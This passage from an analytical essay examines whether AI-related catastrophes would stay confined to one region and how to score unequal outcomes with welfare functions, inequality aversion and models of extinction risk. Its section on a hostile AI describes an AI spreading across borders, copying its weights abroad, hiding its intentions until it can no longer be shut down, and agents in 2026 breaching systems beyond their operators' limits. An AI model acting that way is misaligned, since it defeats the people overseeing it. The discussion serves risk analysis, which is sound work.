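Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers. The affected customers used savings and bank credit to maintain investment and employment during the disruption, and many later found new suppliers.

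This is encouraging, but the disruption was temporary and happened in a healthy world economy. Savings and credit would not make up for the output of a region that never recovered. The effect abroad would depend on what that region had produced. If it had made most of the world's advanced chips, as Taiwan does, everyone would feel the loss for years. If it had grown coffee, growers elsewhere could more easily replace its crop.

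Finance can spread losses faster because investors can sell within minutes and a failed bank cannot repay banks elsewhere. The crisis that began with American mortgages contributed to a fall of about 12% in world trade in 2009, and emergency lending by central banks helped prevent something worse. A similar shock would make many people poorer, but the catastrophe could still be contained unless poor countries became unable to import food.

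### Disease and quarantine

The best evidence that a region can keep a catastrophe out comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared 11 island jurisdictions, including Australia. Four of them held or monitored everyone on arriving ships for five to seven days, and all four delayed the disease, though New Caledonia owed its protection to Australia's quarantine of departing ships.

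| Jurisdiction | Border policy | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict quarantine | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict quarantine | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict quarantine | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Released passengers without symptoms | 52 |
| Tahiti | Released passengers without symptoms | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No control | 190 to 220 |

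In November 1918 the *Talune*, a ship from New Zealand, brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the people. Neighbouring American Samoa kept the disease out until 1920 and then recorded no deaths from it. Delay seems to have saved lives even where quarantine eventually failed, possibly because the virus had become milder, though McLeod and colleagues found little evidence for this or any other explanation.

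Quarantine against the 1918 influenza failed in most countries that tried it. According to *Back to the Future*, they started too late or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms. Travel has since increased, and by 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, which made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

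Quarantine is more likely to keep a disease out of a country when fewer travellers arrive. Suppose one arrival in 1,000 is infected and quarantine catches 99% of those. A country with 10,000 arrivals a month would miss one infected person every ten months on average, so it would have about a 30% chance of getting through a year without missing anyone. If it cut arrivals to 100 a month, the chance would be about 99%.

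*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Age-adjusted excess deaths averaged 64.8 per 100,000 people in island jurisdictions and 194.3 in the others. The five jurisdictions whose governments tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged slightly fewer deaths than normal.

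Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. This link was no longer statistically significant among the 19 islands for which Boyd and colleagues could also account for government corruption, so competent government may explain part of the islands' success. China's results show that a country doesn't have to be an island to keep deaths low, but few governments could copy its controls.

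Distance from the centres of the world economy gave little protection. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest excess mortality of any large region, at 311.7 per 100,000, compared with 27.8 in high-income countries. The bypassed region might have fewer visitors than the adopter region, but also fewer hospital beds.

Boyd and colleagues warn that AI could make it easier to engineer a pathogen. An attacker could release it in several airports at once or choose one that spreads for weeks without symptoms, and a seven-day quarantine would then do little. The islands whose quarantines succeeded in 1918 faced a natural disease with a short incubation period.

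### War and famine

If AI helped start a nuclear war, for instance because a state feared losing its power to a rival, the harm could spread far beyond the countries fighting. Missiles can cross continents in about half an hour, and alliances can bring in more countries within days. Smoke from burning cities would spread much more slowly but might kill more people.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the famine that would follow a nuclear war in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to calculate how much soot from the fires would cool the planet, then estimated the effect on each country's crops, fish and livestock. In their smallest scenario, 100 nuclear weapons kill 27 million people in India and Pakistan, and 255 million people worldwide are without food by the end of the second year. In the largest, a war between Russia and the United States and its allies kills 360 million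 people directly and leaves more than 5 billion without food.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and the amount of soot is also in dispute. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a regional nuclear war in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the cooling would be slight. If they are right, a small nuclear war could remain mostly a regional catastrophe, though a war involving thousands of warheads probably couldn't.

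Even the worst case would affect countries unevenly. Xia and colleagues expect that Australia would still have relatively plentiful food, because its wheat would tolerate the cooling, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. They add that both would probably receive many refugees.

Matt Boyd, who led the COVID-19 study, and Nick Wilson have studied which islands could serve as refuges. In a 2020 paper on extreme pandemics, they ranked 20 island nations on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. In a 2023 paper, they examined which islands could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, and added the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to those three.

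A study of New Zealand found that the country would struggle without trade because it imports its refined fuel and many essential components. It could grow enough food but might not be able to keep delivery trucks running. An island might therefore escape the initial harm and still lose much of its modern economy.

### An AI that expands on purpose

Unlike the harms that spread through the other channels, a hostile AI could plan its spread, looking for ways across a border and trying another when one closed. In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories reached the systems of outside organisations and, in some cases, foreign governments, but the laboratories were able to stop them. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get past the boundaries their operators set, but weak evidence about whether one could survive once people tried to shut it down everywhere.

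An AI could be copied abroad quickly. If its weights filled one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 13 minutes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a hostile superintelligence would kill people everywhere. The argument that the catastrophe would not stay in one region rests on four premises. More energy, materials and computing power would always help the superintelligence achieve its goals. It would see people in other regions as a threat, since they could attack it or build a rival. It could reach them through networks, through people it paid or deceived, and eventually through machines. Nobody there could stop it. If all four are true, a border would only delay it.

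One objection is that the AI would need computers to run on, and the governments of the few countries with large AI data centres could shut these down or cut their cables. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a clever AI would hide its intentions until shutting it down no longer worked. They would be assuming that nobody would notice in time, which is hard to assess for a system that does not exist.

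Other regions might have powerful AI of their own. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so defenders might not be far behind either, unless AI had greatly sped up research. The defenders' AI could share the hostile AI's flaw, particularly if its developers had trained it on the hostile AI's answers.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, doubts that superhuman intelligence alone would give AI enough of an advantage to overpower humanity. She argues that people owe much of their success to cooperation and accumulated knowledge, and that they would also have capable AI tools.

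The AI's goals might also be limited. A system that a dictator built to control one country might have no reason to go further. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer enemies. That is true, but attacking every other country at once is risky, and an AI with modest aims might not think it worthwhile.

If one AI became so superior that no state could resist it, only its goals could confine it to a region, and it would probably spread further. There is much less reason to expect this of a hostile AI only as capable as a large criminal organisation or a small army. Such an AI could wreck one region's power grid and hospitals before other governments defeated it. A catastrophe confined to one region is therefore most plausible if a weaker AI, or people using one, caused it.

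### What protection costs

Some defences would also reduce what a region gains from AI.

| Defence | Harm it could limit | Loss of gains from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closing borders to travellers | Disease | Small, since AI services arrive by cable |
| Disconnecting from foreign networks | Worms, hostile AI | Very large for a region that uses foreign models |
| Separate software and AI models | Shared faults | Moderate, if the local versions are worse or dearer |
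| Spare capacity, such as food stocks and manual procedures | Most kinds | Some, since it takes money and staff |

Of these measures, closing a border to people reduces a region's access to AI the least. A region could shut its airports for a year and keep using models hosted in another country. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border closures and economic growth, though most countries kept importing goods throughout.

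In 2019, Iran's government cut the country off from most of the global internet for about a week while keeping a domestic network running. In a country that uses AI hosted abroad, a similar shutdown would keep out a foreign worm but would also disable any hospital or tax office that relied on that AI.

Spare capacity helps in most disasters, but companies with AI would be tempted to cut it. Maersk's volume fell by only 20% after the NotPetya cyberattack, because its staff could handle the rest manually. A shipping company that had replaced those staff with AI might have stopped altogether.

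A region could get most of the gains from foreign AI in normal times and still prepare to disconnect. A clinic could use the best foreign model every day and keep a smaller downloaded one for emergencies, so a cutoff would cause a modest loss. But if clinics everywhere kept the same downloaded model, a flaw in it could disable all their backups at once.

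## Scoring a world whose regions fare differently

Suppose a catastrophe stays inside the stricken region while the leader and the adopter prosper. Two people could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether it was better than the world before AI, because they might weigh the winners and losers differently. A *social welfare function*, a rule that turns many people's conditions into one score for comparing worlds, makes those weights explicit.

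The example below gives each of the four regions an income per head before and after AI. It covers one year, and the next section deals with uncertainty and later generations.

| Region | People | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 billion | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Adopter | 3 billion | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Bypassed | 4 billion | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Stricken | 0.5 billion | $6,000 | $1,500 |

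Average world income rises 4.3-fold, from $14,600 to $63,100. More than half of humanity gains nothing or loses.

### From four incomes to one

The economist Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the unequal incomes people actually have. He called this the *equally distributed equivalent*. If *s* is each region's share of the population and *y* its income, the formula is

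E = (Σ s·y^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

or, when ε is 1, E = exp(Σ s·ln y). The number ε is the *aversion to inequality*. At 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. At 1, a dollar for someone on $6,000 counts ten times as much as a dollar for someone on $60,000, and at 2 it counts a hundred times as much.

With ε = 2 and incomes in thousands of dollars, the calculation is short:

- before: E = 1 / (0.0625/60 + 0.375/20 + 0.5625/6) = 8.8
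- after: E = 1 / (0.0625/600 + 0.375/60 + 0.5/6 + 0.0625/1.5) = 7.6

The table repeats this for other values.

| Aversion to inequality | Equivalent before | Equivalent after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average income) | $14,600 | $63,100 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | $12,500 | $32,900 | 2.6 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | $10,900 | $17,400 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | $9,700 | $10,700 | 1.1 |
| 2 | $8,800 | $7,600 | 0.86 |
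| 3 | $7,800 | $4,900 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited (only the poorest count) | $6,000 | $1,500 | 0.25 |

The world after AI scores better than the world before it if inequality aversion is below about 1.7, and worse if it is above.

The row for 1 also applies to a utilitarian who thinks that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. She would judge the change to be as good as a 1.6-fold rise in everyone's income. Adding up well-being and averaging it give the same result as long as the population stays the same.

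At an aversion of 2, an extra $270 trillion a year for the leader's people raises the world's equivalent income by only about $54. The adopter's gains raise it by about $660, and the stricken region's losses lower it by about $2,400.

Small transfers could therefore reverse this result. If the leader sent the stricken region $560 billion a year, or $1,120 per person, the score would return to its old level of $8,800. That is less than 0.2% of the leader's income, a smaller share than rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2025. Transferring 0.75% of its income would fully restore the region's old income and raise the score to about $10,000. So on this measure, the aftermath is bad mainly because the leader gives so little.

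### What people say about inequality

Published estimates of inequality aversion vary enough that some make the example an improvement and others make it a change for the worse. Sterck (2025), in *How Many Days to Get a Dollar?*, asked people to compare individuals on different incomes and to divide money among them. Average inequality aversion was 2.11 among 248 academics and policymakers, and 2.41 among 2,268 members of the public in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States. At either average, the example is a change for the worse.

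Other methods give lower values. *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2025) cites a cross-country estimate of 1.92 by Kot and Paradowski, which leads to the same conclusion as Sterck's. It also cites Eden and Freitas, who inferred the value from what people buy and got 0.6 to 1.2 for the United States and up to 1.6 for poorer countries. At those values the world after AI is better, though only slightly at 1.6.

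These estimates don't settle how to compare regions. Sterck's experts were people who had come to hear him present the study, and his public came from an online panel. He asked about individuals, and somebody who would give generously to the poorer of two strangers might feel much less obliged towards a poorer country, as the size of aid budgets suggests. At an aversion of 2, a dollar in the stricken region after AI is worth 160,000 times as much as a dollar in the leading region, and no government acts on such a weighting.

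The World Bank nonetheless uses an aversion of 2 in effect. Its Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach a standard, currently $28 a day. Someone on $14 a day counts as 2 and someone on $7 as 4. In the example, the gap widens from 1.16 to 1.34, so the world would be worse off by the Bank's measure even though its average income had quadrupled. Sterck expresses the same ranking as the average time it takes to get a dollar, which rises from 60 minutes to 69 in the example.

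Kraay and colleagues chose this measure for its simplicity. They prove that, among measures that respond to inequality, only this one meets three conditions: the world's score is the population-weighted average of its regions' scores, the units are incomes or ratios of incomes, and there is at most one reference income to choose. Those conditions imply an aversion of 2, which they also defend by citing the estimates. A reader who cared less about simplicity could reasonably choose 1.5 and get the opposite answer.

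The choice already affects comparisons between real countries. In 2019 the average income in the United States was 42% higher than in France, but its gap measured against $25 a day was also larger, at 1.22 compared with France's 0.58. Atkinson likewise found that countries' rankings depended heavily on the degree of inequality aversion chosen.

The example also ignores inequality within each region, which matters more as the aversion rises. If 50 million people in the stricken region lived on $0.25 a day, the lowest income that Kraay and colleagues allow in their data, the world's score at an aversion of 2 would fall from $7,600 to $5,100. A measure this sensitive to the very poorest depends on income data that would be hardest to collect in a disaster area.

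### Priority, enough and the worst off

Aversion to inequality can reflect the idea that money does less for people who already have a lot, or the separate idea that well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Parfit (1997) illustrates the second idea with Thomas Nagel's case of a family choosing where to live. One move would help a healthy child a great deal, and the other would help a disabled child somewhat less. A utilitarian counts only the size of the benefits, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit called the general principle the *Priority View*.

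To apply the Priority View to the four regions, we have to choose how much priority the worse off get. Suppose well-being is 5 + ln(*y*/60), with income again in thousands of dollars, so that life is just worth living at about $400 a year. If we apply Atkinson's formula to well-being instead of income, the world after AI is better at an aversion of 1, almost exactly equal at 2, and worse at 3. Someone who believes in priority for the worse off could therefore defend any of these three verdicts.

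Another view is that inequality doesn't matter morally as long as everyone has enough, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, reached a similar view, partly because giving priority to the worse off seems misplaced when everyone concerned is well off. It would favour a small benefit to the rich over a larger one to the super-rich, though neither group needs help. In the example, the difference between $60,000 in the adopter region and $600,000 in the leader region would have no moral importance on this view.

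It is hard to decide where to draw the poverty line. The table uses several that Sterck compares and adds one of $70 a day for illustration.

| Line per person per day | People below it before | People below it after |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 or $3.65 | None | None |
| $6.85 | None | 0.5 billion |
| $21.50 or $30 | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| $70 | 7.5 billion | 4.5 billion |

A poverty line of $2.15 a day misses the catastrophe, because the region's average income of $1,500 a year is $4.11 a day. (In a real region with that average, many people would be below $2.15.) The new world scores worse than the old one with a line of $6.85 and much better with a line of $70. With a line of $30, the number of poor people does not change, but the total they would need to reach the line rises from about $22 trillion to $25 trillion a year. Sterck objects to all such lines because they treat a person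 on $2.16 a day and a millionaire as equally free of poverty. About a third of the people in his surveys thought in terms of a line, while about half saw poverty as a continuum.

*Maximin* ranks worlds by the condition of whoever is worst off. John Rawls made it famous with his principle that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In the example, the lowest income falls from $6,000 to $1,500, so maximin ranks the new world as worse, whatever the gains elsewhere. Critics find this too extreme because it would reject a world that cured every disease in the adopter region if a single person in the stricken region lost a dollar. Rawls meant the principle for the institutions of one society and declined to apply it between countries.

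### Inequality between and within regions

A measure of inequality leaves out how rich the world is. Atkinson's index is 1 − E/average income, the share of total income that the world could give up without loss of welfare if it divided the rest equally. In the example, the index rises from 0.26 to 0.72 at an aversion of 1, where welfare improves, and from 0.40 to 0.88 at an aversion of 2, where welfare declines. A rise in inequality therefore doesn't determine whether the new world is worse.

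An index devised by the economist Henri Theil divides neatly into a part between regions and a part within them. The part between regions is

T = Σ (income share) × ln(income share ÷ population share)

The measure is 0 if every region has the same average income. In the example it rises from 0.32 to 1.20, mainly because the leading region, with 6% of the people, ends up with 59% of the income.

The within-region part of inequality is the average of each region's own index, weighted by its share of income. If inequality inside every region were 0.3 before and after AI, differences between regions would make up about half of all inequality before AI and 80% afterwards. But AI might also concentrate wealth among those who own the machines in the leader region. If the index there rose to 1, the within-region part would grow to 0.72 and differences between regions would make up 63% of the total.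 Redistribution inside the leader region could then substantially reduce world inequality without helping anyone in the other three.

Kraay and colleagues similarly split inequality into between-country and within-country factors that multiply together. Their between-country factor, which is 1 when all countries have the same average income, fell from 3.4 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2019, largely because China and India grew quickly. Inequality within countries hardly changed. In the example, the between-region factor rises from 1.7 to 8.3. It starts lower than the real factor because four regions can't show all the differences among countries, but the increase would be far larger than the fall from 1990 to 2019.

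### Deaths and length of life

The example so far has counted everyone in the stricken region as poorer but alive, whereas the disaster in the scenario kills a great many people. Income scores handle death badly, because any rule that averages over survivors can give a better score when the poorest die. If all 500 million people in the region died, the survivors' equivalent income at an aversion of 2 would be $10,500, which is higher than both the $7,600 with the victims alive and poor and the $8,800 before AI.

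Adding up well-being avoids this, since each death removes a life that was worth living. With the well-being formula above, the total is 26.3 (in billions of units) before AI, 30.1 afterward if everyone survives, and 29.4 if the whole stricken region dies. The deaths lower the total, but the new world still ranks above the old one because 3 billion people in the adopter region have tripled their incomes. Many people would reject that ranking, and some would say that no gain in income to people who are already comfortable can make up for so many deaths.

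Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of welfare. They imagine a person who would face a country's death rates and spread of consumption without knowing who she would be there. The measure is the factor by which consumption in a reference country would have to change for her to find the two countries equally attractive. By this measure, Western Europe is much closer to the United States than its GDP implies, while many developing countries are further behind.

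A simplified version compares each region with its own past. Leaving out leisure, and treating income as consumption,

ln λ = (L′/L) × u′ − u

where L and L′ are life expectancy before and after, u and u′ are well-being before and after, and λ is the equivalent change in income. The constant of 5 in the well-being formula is close to the value Jones and Klenow chose to match what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose life expectancy is 75 everywhere at first, then rises to 85 in the leader region and falls to 45 in the stricken one.

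| Region | Change in income | Equivalent change, counting length of life |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 times | 26 times |
| Adopter | 3 times | 3 times |
| Bypassed | None | None |
| Stricken | 0.25 times | 0.15 times |
| World | 1.60 times (at an aversion of 1) | 1.64 times |

The world's score goes up slightly, although people in the stricken region have lost 30 years of life and people in the leader region have gained 10. The ten years count almost twice as much as the thirty because the formula values a year according to what the person can spend in it, and a year on $1,500 is worth less than a fifth of a year on $600,000. A person choosing between her own possible lives might accept that reasoning, but it is much harder to accept as a way of comparing different people's lives. If every year of life had the same value instead, the thirty lost years would count three times as much as the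 ten gained.

The measure also handles sudden disasters poorly, because it assumes that a year's death rates will continue. Jones and Klenow warn in their appendix that it is not good at capturing transitions. If a catastrophe killed a fifth of a region's people in one year, that year's death rates would imply a life expectancy of about five years. The next year, with death rates back to normal, the measure would barely reflect the catastrophe. It suits a region with lasting ill health better than one that has just been through a war.

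### Whether the gap itself is bad

All the welfare functions above value equality only as a consequence of how they value each person's well-being. Some philosophers think that inequality is also bad in itself. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, called this view *telic egalitarianism* and raised the *levelling-down objection* against it. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even if this makes the better off worse off and helps nobody.

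If a second disaster reduced every region in the four-region world to $1,500, inequality between regions would vanish, and Atkinson's and Theil's indexes would both fall to zero. A telic egalitarian would have to say the world had improved in one respect, though nobody had gained and 7.5 billion people had become destitute. None of the welfare functions would rise, which is a good reason to use them instead of inequality indexes to judge whole worlds.

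One reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect but far worse overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory must be plausible about what makes outcomes better, as well as about which outcomes are better overall. In his view, levelling down is not better in any respect.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues against a premise behind the objection, that an outcome can't be better or worse in any respect unless it is so for somebody. One problem for this premise is that some choices affect who is born. If a policy leads to different people living worse lives a century later, it makes none of them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think the outcome is worse. If Temkin is right, inequality can be bad without being bad for anyone. This removes the supposed contradiction,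 but someone can still see nothing good in universal destitution without relying on the premise.

*Deontic egalitarians* avoid the objection because they condemn unjust treatment, not inequality itself. How the gap between regions arose would therefore matter a great deal to them. It would be unjust if the leader had withheld medicine it had promised, or if its AI had caused the catastrophe, but it might not be if one region had invented something first.

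Parfit also described a divided world whose two halves do not know of each other, in which either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everybody is at 140. He thought many people would prefer the second outcome, even though its total is lower. Since the two halves have no contact, that preference can't rest on envy or domination, and the Priority View explains it just as well as a belief in equality does.

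Real regions affect each other, which is the strongest reason to care about the gap between them. A much richer region can outbid poorer ones for land and chips, dictate terms or win wars easily. Reducing its advantage could then help somebody, so the levelling-down objection wouldn't apply. But an income score doesn't reflect any of this until the poorer region loses money. Two worlds could have identical incomes even if the bypassed region had a say over its future in only one of them.

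### Counting people or counting regions

The calculations so far give each person the same weight. If each region counted equally instead, the stricken region's weight would rise from 6% to 25%. At an aversion of 2, the score would fall from $10,000 to $4,700, and the level of aversion at which the verdict changes would drop from about 1.7 to 1.3.

Counting people is a safer rule for income than counting regions, because the result of counting regions depends on where the borders are. At an aversion of 1.4, the four-region world is worse after AI when each region counts once. If the adopter region were three countries of 1 billion people each, the same incomes would make the world better after AI, though nobody's life would be different. Counting regions has some appeal if a people's language, institutions or self-government matter apart from its members' incomes, but loss of self-government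 could be reported alongside the income result.

Migration shows the same weakness in regional averages. Suppose 100 million people moved from the bypassed region to the adopter region and earned $20,000 there. The adopter's average income would fall from $60,000 to $58,700, and the bypassed region's would stay at $6,000. A score that counted regions would fall, although the migrants had more than tripled their incomes and nobody else had lost anything. A score that counted people would rise from $7,600 to $7,700 at an aversion of 2.

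Escape from the stricken region would matter far more. If half of its people reached the bypassed region and earned what people there earn, the score would rise from $7,600 to $8,600, almost the level before AI, provided the newcomers didn't reduce their hosts' incomes. If incomes in the bypassed region fell by about 15%, the gain would disappear, and 4 billion people who had no part in the catastrophe would be paying for the refugees' safety.

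## Risk, bystanders and the long run

A score for a single year compares worlds whose conditions are already known, but governments deciding whether to build more powerful AI would be choosing between gambles. Two gambles with the same average result can differ in who survives, who faces the risk and what happens afterwards.

### Separate dangers and a common one

If ten regions each have a 10% chance of ruin, one will be ruined on average. This is true whether the regions face separate dangers or a shared one, such as a hidden flaw in an AI system they all use.

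| Result | Separate dangers | One common danger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ruined regions | 1 | 1 |
| At least one ruined | 65% | 10% |
| At least five ruined | 0.16% | 10% |
| All ten ruined | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Adding up each region's expected well-being gives both columns the same score, because the sum depends on each region's own 10% chance of failure, not on the chance that two regions fail together. Jones (2023) acknowledges that his method has this feature in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which models how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. The method treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent.

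Later generations are a good reason to prefer separate regional dangers to a common one. Suppose ten regions each face a 10% chance of destruction, each region is worth 1, and the descendants of any survivors are worth another 100. The expected value is almost 109 if the dangers are independent, and 99 if a single danger would destroy all ten regions together. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a similar point about individuals. A family can outlast the death of any one member by having children, but nothing replaces an extinct species. A ruined region that its neighbours could resettle is like one member of the family, although resettlement would not bring back its people or, usually, its language.

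Survivors can also send food and engineers, which is much easier when one region in ten has failed than when eight have. They can learn from the failure too. Suppose all ten regions plan to install the same AI system, which has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If they install it together, the expected loss is one region. If one region goes first and the others wait, the expected loss is a tenth of a region. Waiting helps only if the flaw appears quickly, and the first region bears the whole risk for the other nine.

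The drawback of separate dangers is a 65% chance that some regions will suffer while others prosper, which cannot happen when all ten regions have the same outcome.

### A fair chance and a fair result

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known example of unfairness under risk. Someone can either give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The winner gets a utility of 4 and the loser gets 0. The total is 4 either way, so a rule that adds up expected utility ranks the two options equally, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. He was objecting to John Harsanyi, who had proved in 1955 that if a society ranks gambles by expected utility and respects its members' own expected utilities, it has to rank them by a weighted sum of those utilities. A government choosing which of two provinces will host a dangerous AI laboratory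 faces the same problem, except that it is allocating a danger instead of a prize.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, answers that if having had a fair chance is worth something to Bob, the utility numbers should include it. He prefers to judge gambles by their results. His example is a change in the climate that will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse, leaving a much worse distribution either way. Everybody's expected well-being might be no lower than before, so the change would count as harmless under a rule based only on expectations, although it is certain to end badly.

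His own rule calculates the equally distributed equivalent, which Atkinson applied to incomes, for well-being in each possible outcome, then averages the results weighted by probability. For example, two regions might both have a well-being of 4 and could try a new AI system. In a split gamble, a coin toss decides which region rises to 9 and which falls to 0. In a shared gamble, both rise to 9 or both fall to 0. The table uses a square root to represent aversion to inequality.

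| Rule | No gamble | Split gamble | Shared gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected well-being | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected average of square roots | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 4 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The first rule accepts the split gamble, which is sure to leave one region destitute. The second rejects the shared gamble, even though both regions would choose it and would end up equally well off. Fleurbaey's rule rejects the split gamble and accepts the shared one.

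The same reasoning makes his rule favour shared risks over separate ones. If a surviving region scores 1 and a ruined one 0, ten regions with separate 10% risks score 0.82, and ten with a shared 10% risk score 0.9. Fleurbaey defends this because he thinks the wish to avoid a general catastrophe is attractive only when people fear for the next generations, and his model already counts everyone who will ever live. But the model also assumes a fixed number of people, and an AI catastrophe might determine whether later generations exist at all. He also cites Ralph Keeney's point that avoiding catastrophe means concentrating risk on some people. If every option ruins one region in ten on average, the surest way to avoid losing all of them is to pick one region and sacrifice it.

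### Models with one population

The best-known economic models of AI and extinction avoid these questions because they have only one population, which gains together and dies together. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance of extinction each time. He chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and made up the risk for illustration. It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

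g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. As people get richer v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that they would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, so they would stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, they would never start. Longer lives change the answer more than greater wealth does. In a second model, also with a risk aversion of 2, 10% growth is worth a one-time 4.9% risk of extinction, but a 29% risk if AI also halves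 the death rate.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much stricter. They compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to 30% growth with one. They find that a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction.

This figure depends heavily on how they value life. Their published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth some 430 years of consumption. If it were worth six, as in Jones's model, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 16%. Their argument for spending more on AI safety depends less on this value. With a year of life worth six years of consumption and logarithmic utility, removing a 1% risk of immediate extinction would still be worth about 15% of consumption every year.

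### When those who choose are not those at risk

Jones notes that people's views of the gamble would depend heavily on their income. Poor people have more to gain from higher living standards, so they might accept a larger risk than rich people would. But this assumes that poor people would share in the gains.

In the four-region world, suppose AI raises incomes tenfold in the leader region and threefold in the adopter, while incomes in the other two regions, with 4.5 billion people between them, stay at $6,000. There is no regional catastrophe, but there is some chance that AI kills everyone. If well-being is 5 + ln(*y*/60), as in the comparison of worlds, and death counts as zero, the largest acceptable risk is as follows.

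| Whose well-being decides | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Leader | 32% |
| Adopter | 22% |
| The two regions that gain nothing | 0% |
| Everyone's, added up | 14% |
| One representative person on the average income | 29% |

The acceptable risk would therefore be twice as high in a model with a representative person as in one that adds up each person's utility. Even in the second model, the acceptable risk would include a 14% chance of killing 4.5 billion people who were offered nothing. These figures assume logarithmic utility and would be far lower with more risk aversion, but regions that gain nothing would still have no reason to accept any risk.

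Compensation could change that. If the risk were 5%, raising incomes in the two excluded regions by about 15%, or $915 per person, would leave their people as well off in expectation as before. This would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or about 1.4% of the leader's new income. The leader would have to make a promise to pay that it could not easily break, and the payments would still not give the recipients a say.

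Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies. They think these people's careers suggest an exceptional tolerance for existential risk, and that competition might push them to take the risk even without that tolerance. Defenders of taking the risk can reply that no technology would have spread if every bystander had a veto, and that people who took no part in inventing vaccines have gained enormously from them. This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent to small risks, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate if things went wrong.

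### Whether many societies are safer than one

If the gamble succeeds and the regions remain different, their diversity could protect humanity, because a mistake by one government would not be made everywhere. Europe's division into rival states is the usual example. Portugal turned Columbus down and Spain later paid for his voyage, while in the 1430s a single Chinese court could end the country's great ocean expeditions. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that this long fragmentation was essential to Europe's later growth.

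The protection exists only if one society can fail without the others failing too. Regions that all depend on the leader's AI would share its flaws, even if their languages and laws differed. The bypassed region might offer the best protection, since its farms would keep working if AI systems everywhere failed. That is no reason to keep 4 billion people poor, because richer regions could buy similar protection with food stocks and backup systems.

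The case against diversity is that separate societies can also destroy one another. Rivalry among European states brought centuries of war as well as exploration. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some future technology might be so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation could survive only with strong global governance. If so, each additional independent power would increase the risk that somebody uses it.

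A toy calculation combines the two effects. Each society has a 10% chance of ruining itself in a century, independently of the others, and each pair has a small chance of starting a war that ruins everybody.

| Number of societies | Chance that all are ruined, with a war risk of 0.1% per pair | With a war risk of 1% per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
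| 10 | 4.4% | 36% |

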